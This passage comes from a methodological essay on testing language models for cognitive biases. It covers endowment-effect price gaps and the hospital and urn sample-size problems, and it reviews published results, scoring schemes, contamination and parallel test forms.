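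Tak and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from helpfulness training, which may lead a model to default to fair prices rather than self-interested ones. This would fit the low selling prices, but it fits the high buying prices less well. A fair price for a mug is the same whoever owns it, so a model that always named the fair price would have no gap between its buying and selling prices. Selling at $5.17 and buying at $7.89 gives the other party a good deal both times, which is closer to generosity than to fairness.

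Another possible explanation is that the model is repeating a price range it has learned. Suppose it has learned that mugs like this one cost between $5 and $8. It gives $5 when a prompt asks for the minimum selling price and $8 when a prompt asks for the maximum buying price. Its answers don't depend on what the mug is worth to an owner or on anyone's interests. The cautious people whom Chapman and colleagues describe would do the reverse, asking for $8 as sellers and offering $5 as buyers.

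A tester could separate generosity from the price-range explanation with three changes to the test:

| Change | If the model is generous | If it gives the ends of a price range |
|---|---|---|
| A machine trades the goods at random prices, and no person gains or loses by it | The gap should disappear | The gap should remain |
| The model answers yes or no at each price, without "minimum" or "maximum" | The gap should remain | The gap should disappear |
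| A version of the model from before its helpfulness training answers the same prompts | The gap should disappear | The gap should remain |

Comparing the versions with and without chat training is the most direct test of Tak and colleagues' suggestion, which is about training. It is also the most awkward test to run, because a model without chat training only continues a text. So the prompt should look like a form with an empty line for the price, and the trained version has to get the same form. If both versions show the reversed gap, helpfulness training didn't create it.

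Another useful test would change who benefits from the price. If the model trades on behalf of a user, helpfulness should raise its selling price and lower its buying price, because both changes benefit the user. If the gap then changed from negative to positive, that would support the idea that the model adjusts its price to please someone, whereas a gap that stayed at about −$2.70 would count against it.

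To find out which of the two prices is out of line, a tester can add a third prompt, based on the choosers in the Simon Fraser experiment: "You can have either this mug or a sum of money. What is the smallest sum you would take instead of the mug?" If the answer is about $5, the buying price is out of line, and if it is about $8, the selling price is. Because the prompt contains the word "smallest", it is better to ask this as a series of yes-or-no questions as well.

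Tak and colleagues think models may need training in how to state a private value, or examples in the prompt that explain buying, selling and bargaining. Explaining the rules seems reasonable, but worked examples are riskier, because an example in which the buying and selling prices are both $6 also shows the model which answer the tester expects.

### How far a stated price can move

Both explanations assume that the model has a fairly stable idea of what a mug is worth. *Cash or Comfort?* gives some reason to doubt this. Cedro and colleagues looked at the payment that a model would accept on a user's behalf for a 60-minute wait, and repeated the question with ten changes to the prompt. Translating it had the largest effect:

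| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

According to Cedro and colleagues, some of the increases reached two orders of magnitude. Llama's price in Chinese rose even more, from under €1 to an amount beyond the end of the list. The researchers found that the pattern doesn't clearly support the idea that the models infer a cost of living from the language.

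Prices also varied with the wording of the English prompt. Mixtral's asking price was €31.98 for an appointment with a doctor and €2.10 for one with a lawyer. Telling it to reason before answering lowered its price for an appointment of unspecified type from €7.95 to €0.55. Llama gave nearly the same price for every English prompt, but its stability in English did not predict its behavior in other languages. In one case, a single extra or missing space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no, even at temperature 0.

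These prices are all amounts that a model would accept. They do not test the endowment effect, because there are no buying prices to compare them with and waiting for an appointment is not a good that anyone owns. But a valuation test subtracts one price of this kind from another, so the instability of both prices affects its result.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers willingness to pay from a model's choices instead of asking it to state a price. The method presents options that differ in their features and price, then fits a formula in which a feature such as a view adds *a* points to an option's appeal and each extra dollar subtracts *b* points. The view is then worth *a/b* dollars. If the view adds 1.2 points and each dollar subtracts 0.04, the estimated willingness to pay is $30. The larger models' choices mostly fitted such a formula and made economic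 sense, while smaller models often favoured an option because of its place in the list. Even with this method, paraphrasing the prompts produced a wide spread of estimates.

### Prices from newer models

No study seems to have asked the leading models of 2026 matched buying and selling questions about ordinary goods. The closest is a pricing experiment with gambles, reported in the blog post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*. It used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 28 pairs of gambles and each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

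The post illustrates the result with two sales leads. One has an 80 percent chance of a $300 job and the other a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job, so they are worth $240 and $280 on average. The model recommends calling the safer lead first, but when asked in a separate session how much to sell each lead for, it puts the higher price on the riskier one. The two answers conflict, though either is defensible alone. Psychologists have long observed this conflict in people and call it preference reversal. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money on offer.

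The experiment has no buying prices, so it can't show an endowment effect, but it gives a reason not to expect valuation and exchange tests to agree. A model could refuse to trade a mug for chocolate and still name a low selling price for the mug. Lottery tickets and other gambles are also poor items for a valuation test with only a selling question, since a high price may come from the size of the prize.

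### Why one pair of prompts is not enough

GPT-4o was one of the steadier models in *Cash or Comfort?*, but its price for the 60-minute wait still ranged from €2.49 to €10.88 across the original prompt and its ten variants. A typical variant multiplied or divided the price by about 1.5. By a rough calculation, if the wording of the selling and buying prompts in a valuation test each shifted the price that much, independently of each other, the ratio between the two prices would typically be off by a factor of 1.8, and in one test out of twenty by a factor of more than 3.2. A single pair of prompts could therefore produce a twofold gap like the human one, or a reversed gap like Qwen3's, even if ownership made no difference.

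This probably overstates the problem for a careful test. Some of the variants changed the language or the type of appointment, which is more than a light rewording. Also, when the selling and buying prompts share most of their text, anything in the shared part that raises one price will tend to raise the other. But the words for selling and buying have to differ, and they may matter most.

Running the same prompts more often doesn't help. Cedro and colleagues put the uncertainty in GPT-4o's €5.32 at about 30 cents either way, because they had many answers to that one prompt. The first-person version moved the price by almost ten times as much. If every wording appears with every item, the uncertainty in the average gap comes from three sources:

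variance of the average gap ≈ I/(number of items) + W/(number of wordings) + D/(total number of answer pairs)

Here *I* is how much the gap varies between items, *W* how much it varies between wordings, and *D* how much it varies between repeated runs of the same prompts. More runs reduce only the last term. Malberg and colleagues had up to 1,000 assets, which makes the first term tiny, but only one wording, so the second term was not reduced. Tak and colleagues also used one buying prompt and one main selling prompt, and the two extra selling prompts changed the price by $1.04 and $1.33. With 25 pairs of wordings and enough items, the factor of 3.2 in the GPT-4o example would shrink to about 1.26.

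Ratios are more useful than dollar differences because they give a pen and an umbrella equal weight. The tester can take the logarithm of WTA/WTP for each pair, average over the wordings for each item, and then average over the items. With logarithms, doubling a price counts as much as halving it, and a positive result means that selling prices are higher. It also helps to report how many items and how many wordings have a positive gap when taken separately. An average of zero could mean either that nearly every gap is close to zero or that half the wordings double the selling price and the other half double the buying price.

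## Testing sample-size neglect with the hospital problem

Unlike the mug questions, the hospital problem has a correct answer. Its other two options come from different mistakes, but at least one published test of language models has treated them as the same mistake.

### The question and how people answer it

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described a town with two hospitals. The larger has about 45 births a day and the smaller about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. For one year, each hospital counted the days when more than 60 percent of the babies born were boys. Which hospital recorded more such days? The options were the larger hospital, the smaller hospital and "about the same" (within 5 percent of each other).

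Of 95 undergraduates, 53 chose "about the same", 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 correctly chose the smaller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how likely a sample result is by how closely it resembles the population. A day with 60 percent boys is equally close to an even split in either hospital, so it seems equally likely in both. Participants in another of their tests also ignored sample size, giving the same probability of an average height above six feet for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 men.

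The 21 correct answers are weak evidence that a fifth of the students understood the problem, because another 21 students chose the opposite answer. We would expect this even split if the 42 students who picked a hospital had guessed at random.

Success rates in later studies range from 0 to 85 percent, depending on the participants and the wording, according to Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) in *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*. The problem is easier when the two samples differ more in size, when the result is as extreme as possible (such as all boys), and when the larger sample is listed first among the options. In their own test of 2,643 school students in Luxembourg, only 10 percent solved it, and success had almost no relation to mathematical skill (a correlation of 0.09). *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* (2020) also reports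 no significant difference between groups with different levels of training, from introductory students to academics. Nearly all participants gave either the correct answer or the standard error.

The human success rate depends on the version of the question, so a fair comparison uses results from people who answered the same version as the model.

### Working out the answer

With 15 births, exactly nine boys is 60 percent, so "more than 60 percent" means at least ten. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 equally likely sequences of boys and girls. Counting those with 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 boys gives

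3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 4,944

which is 15.1 percent of the total, or about 55 days a year. With 45 births, 27 boys is exactly 60 percent, so the day needs at least 28. The same method gives 6.8 percent, or about 25 days. The smaller hospital therefore has more than twice as many such days, which is far outside the 5 percent margin.

This follows from the standard deviation of the daily share of boys, which is 1/(2√n) for n births. It is about 13 percentage points in the smaller hospital and 7.5 in the larger. A day with 60 percent boys is 10 points above average, which is less than one standard deviation in the smaller hospital but about 1.3 in the larger.

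A small change in wording alters the numbers a good deal, because 60 percent of both 15 and 45 is a whole number:

| Condition | 15 births a day | 45 births a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 60 percent boys | 15.1% (55 days) | 6.8% (25 days) |
| 60 percent or more | 30.4% (111 days) | 11.6% (42 days) |

The word "about" also matters, because the probabilities depend on the exact number of births. On a day with 14 or 16 births, the smaller hospital's chance of more than 60 percent boys is 21 or 23 percent, and on a day with 44 or 46 births, the larger hospital's is about 9 percent. The smaller hospital's chance is higher in every case. A tester who asks a model for the number of days should therefore not require exactly 55 and 25 unless the prompt fixes the number of births.

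### Three chatbots in 2023

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the problem to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023, and to both again in August along with GPT-4. They kept the original numbers and all three options but left out the definition of "about the same". They recorded one answer per model on each date:

| Model and date | Choice | Reason given |
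|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, March | Larger | A larger sample makes such days more likely |
| Bard, March | Larger | Small samples stray further from the true share, so the smaller hospital has fewer such days |
| ChatGPT-3.5, August | Smaller | None |
| Bard, August | Smaller | Small samples vary more, along with a faulty calculation |
| GPT-4, August | Smaller | Small samples vary more |

In their main text, Talboy and Fuller contrast GPT-4's correct answer from August with the other two models' wrong answers from March. In August all three models chose the smaller hospital, so the test does not show that GPT-4 was better than the others at that time. The appendix wrongly lists "about the same" as the correct answer, but the main text names the smaller hospital.

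ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard both wrongly chose the larger hospital and gave its larger sample as the reason, so they took sample size into account but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Sample-size neglect doesn't predict this answer, because someone who ignores sample size has no reason to favour either hospital. Most people in the original experiment said "about the same", and only 22 percent chose the larger hospital. Talboy and Fuller are therefore too quick to describe the two wrong answers as "much like human reasoners".

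The prompt makes it even harder to compare the model with people. It began with the instruction to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials" and allowed guesses. This is a form of role priming, which means telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person. A wrong answer could therefore be an imitation of how a person would answer.

With only one answer per date, chance could also explain some of the change between March and August. A model that chooses between the two hospitals at random, with equal odds, will pick the larger in March and the smaller in August a quarter of the time.

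### Scoring the choice

A tester should count the three choices separately and keep a fourth category for replies with no clear choice:

- **Smaller hospital:** the keyed (correct) answer.
- **About the same:** the human-like answer, meaning the wrong answer that most people gave. It is what sample-size neglect predicts.
- **Larger hospital:** a reversed answer, which treats large samples as more variable or comes from a guess.
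- **No clear choice:** a refusal, or a reply that names two options.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two wrong answers. Suppose two models each choose the smaller hospital in 40 of 100 runs. The first says "about the same" in 50 runs and picks the larger hospital in 10, while the second says "about the same" in 10 and picks the larger hospital in 50. Both are 40 percent accurate, but only the first shows much sign of sample-size neglect.

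The number of reversed answers also helps to correct for lucky guesses. If guesses fall equally on the two hospitals, then

share that knew the answer ≈ share choosing the smaller − share choosing the larger

This is zero for Tversky and Kahneman's students and 40 − 10 = 30 percent for the first model above. The correction fails if the model tends to pick whichever option comes first, so the tester should shuffle the order. If reversed answers come from a real misconception, as ChatGPT-3.5's explanation in March suggests, the formula underestimates how often the model knew the answer.

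Asking for two numbers instead of a choice gives a finer measure of sample-size neglect. The prompt can ask how many days in a year each hospital should expect more than 60% of its newborns to be boys. A model that neglects sample size will give about the same number for both, while one that gets the direction right but underestimates the effect might give 30 for the smaller hospital and 25 for the larger. The choice format would score the second model's answer as correct.

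### Scoring the reason

The reason needs its own score, because a model can choose correctly for a bad reason or choose wrongly after giving a good one. Bard did both. In March it correctly wrote that results from the smaller hospital would be further from the true percentage, but then concluded that this made days with over 60 percent boys less likely there.

In its August reply, Bard correctly chose the smaller hospital, even though its calculation favored the larger one. It assumed a 10 percent chance of such a day at both hospitals, but multiplied this by the number of births in a year instead of the number of days. This gave about 1,620 days a year for the larger hospital and 450 for the smaller, both impossible in a 365-day year. Bard then correctly explained why small samples vary more.

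Four categories cover most replies:

1. **Sound:** the reply states that small samples stray further from 50 percent and applies this correctly, or it calculates the probabilities correctly.
2. **Right principle, wrong use:** the reply states that small samples vary more but then makes an error in the arithmetic or the conclusion.
3. **Wrong principle:** the reply states, for example, that more births mean more days with a high share of boys, or that a 50 percent chance of a boy makes the hospitals equal.
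4. **No reason.**

Both of Bard's replies belong in the second category, although one choice was right and the other wrong. ChatGPT-3.5's correct answer in August belongs in the fourth, and counting it as either sound or unsound would be a mistake. The tester can avoid such gaps by asking every model for a choice and a one-sentence reason. Hiding the final choice from whoever scores the reasons also helps, since a correct choice can make a muddled explanation look better than it is.

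### Ten runs each for seven models

A larger test, also from 2023, scored both the models' choices and their reasons. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 classic reasoning tasks, ten times each. They started a fresh session for every run and left the temperature at its default to see how much the answers varied.

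Their version of the hospital problem came from Bruckmaier and colleagues. Hospital A has about 100 births a month and hospital B about 10, and the question is which hospital is more likely to have a month with more than 60 percent boys. The chance is 17 percent for 10 births and 1.8 percent for 100, a nearly tenfold difference, compared with about twofold in the original problem.

For each task, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report how many answers were correct and how many were "human-like". They use that label for two very different things: a correct answer with sound reasoning, and a wrong answer that shows the bias under study. Their totals over all 12 tasks make it possible to separate the two in most cases. Bard, for instance, gave ten biased answers in the whole study, and all ten came from a card-selection task, so none came from the hospital problem. For two models the totals leave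 a range:

| Model | Correct choice, of 10 | Correct with sound reasoning | Usual human error | Other error or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Bard | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 0–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 0–1 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Three models did far better than the Luxembourg students, 10 percent of whom solved the problem. But a third of Bard's correct choices came with faulty reasoning, much like the reasoning in its August reply to Talboy and Fuller. A test that recorded only choices would have scored Bard and Claude 2 the same.

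The other four models chose correctly in only 6 of 40 runs, while picking at random from the three options would give about 13. Most of their errors were not the usual human one, although some of the failures may have been refusals, since Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 42 percent of its runs across all tasks. GPT-3.5 was right in two of its ten runs, so it could easily have been right by chance in the one run that Talboy and Fuller recorded in August. The two prompts differed, though, so its success rate on the original wording may have been higher.

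The wording used by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi has a flaw that may have lowered some models' scores. They ask for the probability that "once in a month" more than 60 percent of the babies will be boys. They mean the share over a whole month, but a reader could take the phrase to mean at least one such day in the month. Hospital B's ten births will mostly fall on different days, and a day whose only birth is a boy has 100 percent boys. On that reading, both hospitals are almost certain to have such a day, and "equally big" is a reasonable answer. Tversky and Kahneman's wording avoids this ambiguity by counting days over a year.

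None of the seven models named the hospital problem in its replies, although most recognised the better-known Monty Hall problem. Contamination is still possible, since a model can reproduce a familiar answer without naming its source. All these results come from 2023 models that developers have since replaced, so they are now more useful as examples of how to score answers than as a guide to how current models behave.

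### A companion question where the larger sample wins

A model that always favours the smaller sample will answer the hospital problem correctly. Tversky and Kahneman's paper contains another question that such a model would get wrong. An urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other. One person draws 5 balls, 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 balls, 12 red and 8 white. The question is which person should be more confident that the urn holds mostly red balls.

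Each red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, so it doubles the odds in favour of red, and each white ball halves them. If both kinds of urn were equally likely at the start, the odds are 2⁴⁻¹ = 8 to 1 after the small sample and 2¹²⁻⁸ = 16 to 1 after the large one, so the person with 20 balls should be more confident. But most people choose the person with 5, because 80 percent red looks more convincing than 60 percent.

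Together, the two questions separate four ways of answering:

| Way of answering | Hospital problem | Urn problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sample size correctly | Smaller hospital | 20 balls |
| Looks only at the percentage | About the same | 5 balls |
| Always favours the smaller sample | Smaller hospital | 5 balls |
| Always favours the larger sample | Larger hospital | 20 balls |

The tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations, run each many times, and compare the most common answers. If a model mostly chooses the smaller hospital but also mostly chooses the 5 balls, its success on the hospital problem is poor evidence that it takes sample size into account.

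## Rewording the sample-size question to separate recall from reasoning

Textbooks, lecture notes and popular books have reprinted the hospital problem for about fifty years, usually with the answer and an explanation. If a language model was trained on much of the web, its training text almost certainly includes the problem. The presence of a test problem and its answer in a model's training text is called contamination. A contaminated model can choose the smaller hospital, and even give a sound reason, by reproducing that text. Scoring the reason as well as the choice exposes muddled explanations, but it doesn't show whether a correct explanation was reproduced from the training text.

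Researchers usually separate recall from reasoning with a parallel form, a new problem with the same logical structure but different wording, story or numbers. A model that applies the rule about small samples should solve both problems, while one that only remembers the answer to the hospital problem should do worse on the new one. In practice, the comparison is harder to interpret because the new problem may also be more difficult, or its keyed answer may be doubtful.

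### Remembered answers

Suri and colleagues encountered this early on with another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, the Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more likely, but 85 percent of people chose it.

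At first ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and "the very next day" ChatGPT answered correctly. Suri and colleagues suggest the change was "perhaps due to" training on human feedback, but an update unrelated to the post could have had the same effect.

They then wrote a parallel version of the Linda question. A woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? ChatGPT chose the longer description in 18 of 20 runs, so whatever had corrected its answer about Linda did not carry over to the new question. The new question was probably not harder, at least by human standards, since only 10 of 20 people made the same mistake.

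A remembered answer can also make a model fail. In 2025, Shelly Soffer and colleagues gave several commercial models altered versions of well-known puzzles, in a study described by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai. In one riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, the father was explicitly the surgeon, but some models still answered that it was the mother. Another puzzle is usually about parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child. In the altered version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

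Researchers disagree about how different a parallel form has to be. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) audited six models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found that accuracy fell when questions were reworded, most of all in the most contaminated subjects. It distinguishes word-for-word memory, which a paraphrase defeats, from memory spread over many texts, which only new material can expose. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) goes further and argues that even a minor variation on a known task might count as contaminated.

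A student who learns from a textbook that small samples vary more, and applies the rule correctly to a new case, has understood something. It seems fair to judge a model by the same standard. If exposure to the rule counted as contamination, almost any question about two sample sizes would be contaminated, because the rule is in every statistics textbook. A correct answer is suspicious if the model has instead learned a shortcut, such as "when a question mentions two samples, pick the smaller". Changing the story won't expose this shortcut if the smaller sample is still the right answer.

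### Three questions put to four models

In the working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025, revised January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked twelve models 16 questions from the psychology of judgment and choice. Three of the questions were about sample size, one famous and two less so, which allows a rough comparison between them.

Each prompt began with general instructions, followed by an answer template in JSON (a standard format for structured data) and then the question, in wording close to that of the original experiment. The template had four fields: the choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation of fewer than 50 words, and a label for whether the reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. The researchers sent each question to each model 100 times at temperature 0.5 and treated every call as a separate participant.

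The model wrote its choice before its explanation, and the prompt ruled out any other notes, so it could not work through the problem in writing first. This favors problems whose answers the model already knows. It also means that the explanation justifies a choice the model had already made.

The three questions were:

- **Hospitals:** Tversky and Kahneman's problem with its original numbers and all three options.
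- **Post offices:** Young men register for the draft, and their national average height is 5 feet 9 inches. Every day for a year, 25 men register at post office A and 100 at post office B, and a clerk records their average height. Which office has more days with an average of 6 feet or more? The third option is that there is no reason to expect more such days at either.
- **Urns:** A small urn holds 10 beads and a large one holds 100, with the same percentages of red and green in both. Someone draws a bead, notes its colour and puts it back, 9 times for the small urn or 15 times for the large one. Which urn gives the better chance of guessing the majority colour? There are only two options, "the small urn" and "the large urn".

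The post office problem comes from Well, Pollatsek and Boyce (1990), in *Understanding the Effects of Sample Size on the Variability of the Mean*, and the urn problem from a 1979 study by Maya Bar-Hillel. For the four largest recent models in the study, the shares of keyed answers were:

| Question | Keyed answer | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Smaller hospital | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
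| Post offices | Post office A (25 men) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Urns | Large urn (15 draws) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama's other 12 answers to the hospital question were not the human-like "about the same", so they were probably "the larger hospital". For the post office question, Llama's answer in all 100 runs was that there was no reason to expect a difference. GPT-4 chose the small urn every time.

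All four models did well on the well-known problem, and two of them failed completely on a less famous one. This could mean that the models recalled the well-known answer, but a tester should check that the two failures were real before concluding that.

### Whether the keyed answers are right

The probabilities in this part are new calculations, not figures from Bini and colleagues.

For the post offices, assume that men's heights have a standard deviation of about 3 inches and that each day's men are drawn independently from the national population. As with the share of boys, the standard deviation of the daily average is proportional to 1/√n, so it is 3/√25 = 0.6 inches for post office A and 3/√100 = 0.3 inches for post office B. An average of 6 feet is 3 inches above the national figure, which is 5 standard deviations for A and 10 for B.

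A result 5 standard deviations above average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. If post office A opened every day, it would record such a day about once every 9,500 years, and post office B effectively never would. Even if heights had a standard deviation of 4 inches, post office A would record one only about every 31 years. In the one year the question covers, both clerks would almost certainly record no such days.

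The keyed answer is still right about the expected numbers, because the chance is tiny at one office and far smaller at the other. But someone who pictures the two records will see only zeros in both, and could defensibly answer that there is "no reason to expect" more at either office. Llama's score of 0 percent could therefore reflect neglect of sample size or a recognition that groups of 25 men don't average 6 feet. The short explanations might show which.

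The flaw was already in the 1990 version of the problem by Well and colleagues, which Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997) reprint in *Intuitions About Sample Size*. That version has the same 25 and 100 men, the same national average and the same 6-foot threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5 feet 10 inches fixes the flaw. Post office A should then record about 17 such days a year, and post office B about one every six years.

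The keyed answer for the urns is correct. The beads go back after each draw, so the number of beads in the urn makes no difference and only the number of draws counts. Suppose 60 percent of the beads are red. The majority colour among the draws is then red if at least 5 of 9 or at least 8 of 15 draws are red:

| Share of the majority colour | Right after 9 draws | Right after 15 draws |
|---|---|---|
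| 60% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| 70% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The large urn is better in every row, but only by about five percentage points when the colours are fairly even, and by less than two when they are very uneven.

GPT-4's choice of the small urn was therefore wrong, but it is doubtful evidence of sample-size neglect. The question offers no "same" option, so someone who ignored the number of draws would have to guess, and guessing would give a mixture of answers rather than the same one in all 100 runs. Leaving out that option also makes the correct answer easier to get. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer cite a 1989 study by Reagan in which removing the option raised people's rate of correct choices by more than 30 percentage points.

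Two other explanations fit GPT-4's answer better. One is that the model may have judged the sample by its size relative to the urn, since 9 draws is a lot for 10 beads and 15 is few for 100. Bar-Hillel suggested that people do this, although Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer consider the evidence mixed. This approach would be right if drawn beads were not returned to the urn, because 9 of the 10 beads would always reveal the majority, while 15 of 100 would reveal a 60 percent majority only about 80 percent of the time.

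The other explanation is that GPT-4 tends to pick whatever is small. It chose the smaller hospital, the post office with fewer men and the small urn. These were options B, A and A, so their position can't explain the choices. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting 100 beads in both urns and labelling the options "9 draws" and "15 draws". The model should then switch to 15 draws if it compares the share of beads drawn from each urn, but stay with 9 if it picks the smaller number.

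Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the correct answer in every run of all three questions. This is harder to explain by a shortcut such as always choosing the small sample, since the correct answer is the small sample in two questions and the large one in the third. The models could still have memorized the answers, because all three problems had been in print for decades.

### Writing parallel forms

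A tester who wants to rule out memory has to write new problems, and can begin by changing the story. Here is one with the same structure as the hospital problem:

"Each seed in a large batch has an even chance of growing into a white or a purple flower. Ana sows 1,000 trays of 8 seeds, and Ben sows 1,000 trays of 32 seeds. Every seed flowers. Who will have more trays in which at least three quarters of the flowers are purple?"

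The options are Ana, Ben and "about the same (within 5 percent of each other)". Ana should have about 145 such trays and Ben 3 or 4. The words "at least" make it clear that exactly three quarters counts.

This version changes both the story and the numbers, so a drop in the score could come from either. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined a similar problem in GSM-Symbolic, a test made from 100 primary-school mathematics questions with 50 new versions of each, in which only names and numbers changed. An earlier study had found lower scores on the new versions across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. When Długosz and colleagues repeated the test with 20 of the models, only 8 showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and after allowing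 for this, the change was no longer significant in half of those 8. Those models may simply have been worse at arithmetic with large numbers.

Sample-size problems need less arithmetic, but their difficulty can still depend on the numbers. People do better when the samples differ more in size and the result is more extreme. Ana and Ben's problem should therefore be easier than the original, because its sample sizes have a ratio of four to one rather than three to one, and its threshold is 75 percent rather than 60 percent.

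The cleanest solution is to write four versions: hospitals with the old numbers, hospitals with new numbers, flowers with the old numbers and flowers with new numbers. If the score falls only when the story changes, the model was probably relying on the familiar wording. If it falls only when the numbers change, the tester should first suspect that the new numbers are harder. Writing several stories also helps, because any one of them may have an oddity that nobody noticed, like the 6-foot average.

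#### Reversing the correct answer

The next change tests whether a model always picks the smaller sample. If the last sentence asks about trays in which *fewer* than three quarters of the flowers are purple, the correct answer changes from Ana to Ben. Ana should have about 855 such trays and Ben about 996. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so, as with the altered surgeon riddle, a model that recognises the type of problem and repeats its usual answer will be wrong.

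The post office problem can also be reversed. In a version by Well and colleagues, 25 men registered at post office A yesterday and 100 at post office B, and the question is which office's average height was closer to the national average. The correct answer is now B, the larger sample. Under the same assumptions as before, B's average is closer about 70 percent of the time, whatever the standard deviation of heights.

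Well and colleagues found that people used sample size better in questions about accuracy than in questions about the tails. They concluded that people know that large samples resemble the population more closely, but don't see what this implies for how much averages vary. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer instead explain the difference by whether a question concerns one sample or many. In their review, questions about a single sample had a median success rate of 76 percent, while questions about many repeated samples, such as a year of daily records, had a median of 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing among three options. Under either explanation, people may find a reversed form easier than the original.

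#### Making sample size irrelevant

A model may also have learned that sample size always matters in questions like these. The tester can check this with a version in which it doesn't. Suppose Ana's trays have 9 seeds each and Ben's have 33, and the question is who will have more trays in which purple flowers outnumber white ones. The two colours are equally likely, and a tray with an odd number of flowers can't have a tie, so purple should outnumber white in about 500 of each gardener's trays, and the correct answer is "about the same".

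The numbers of seeds need to be odd. With 8 and 32 seeds, ties would be possible and more common in the small trays, so Ana would have about 363 trays with a purple majority and Ben about 430. A tester who kept the old numbers and assumed that size didn't matter would mark the right answer as wrong, so the answer to each new version needs to be calculated.

Together, the three questions separate the main ways of answering:

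| Way of answering | At least three quarters purple (8 or 32 seeds) | Fewer than three quarters purple (8 or 32 seeds) | More purple than white (9 or 33 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sample size correctly | Ana | Ben | About the same |
| Always picks the smaller sample | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ignores sample size | About the same | About the same | About the same |

Each shortcut gets one question right, so a correct answer to any single question is weak evidence of reasoning. The tester should ask the questions in separate conversations and swap the names and the order of the options in half the runs.

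#### Cutting off the written reasoning

*The Illusion of Reasoning (2026)* describes another way to detect a remembered answer, in which the model is prevented from writing out its reasoning. A model that still solves the original problem may remember the answer, or it may calculate it without writing anything down. To distinguish these, the test adds a version with the same structure and new values. If the model does well on the original and much worse on the new version, it was probably remembering the answer.

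In the hospital problem, "the smaller hospital" stays correct when the numbers of births change, so a model can answer the new version correctly from memory. The tester can instead ask for the number of days at each hospital, which changes with the numbers of births, or use the reversed question.

### Varying the sample size in steps

All these questions compare two samples, so a model can answer them by knowing only the direction of the effect. A stricter test varies the sample size over several steps and checks whether the model's numbers follow the calculation. Each prompt describes one gardener with 1,000 trays of a given size and asks how many of them will have at least three quarters purple flowers:

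| Seeds per tray | Expected trays out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 313 |
| 8 | 145 |
| 16 | 38 |
| 32 | 3 or 4 |

If the model's numbers fall too slowly as the trays get larger, the tester can express the error as a sample size. The correct answer for trays of 12 seeds is about 73, so a model that answers 73 for trays of 32 is responding as if they held 12. Each tray size again needs its own conversation.

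No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put the hospital problem through such a series, but three papers from 2026 vary the amount of evidence in other tasks.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, varied the sample size in a story with no textbook answer. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject coin-toss bets that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. In some sessions the people had been wary of losses, and in others they had been keen to gamble. The experiment was either "very large", with 10,583 people, or "very small", with 43. The models then decided whether to accept the same bets themselves.

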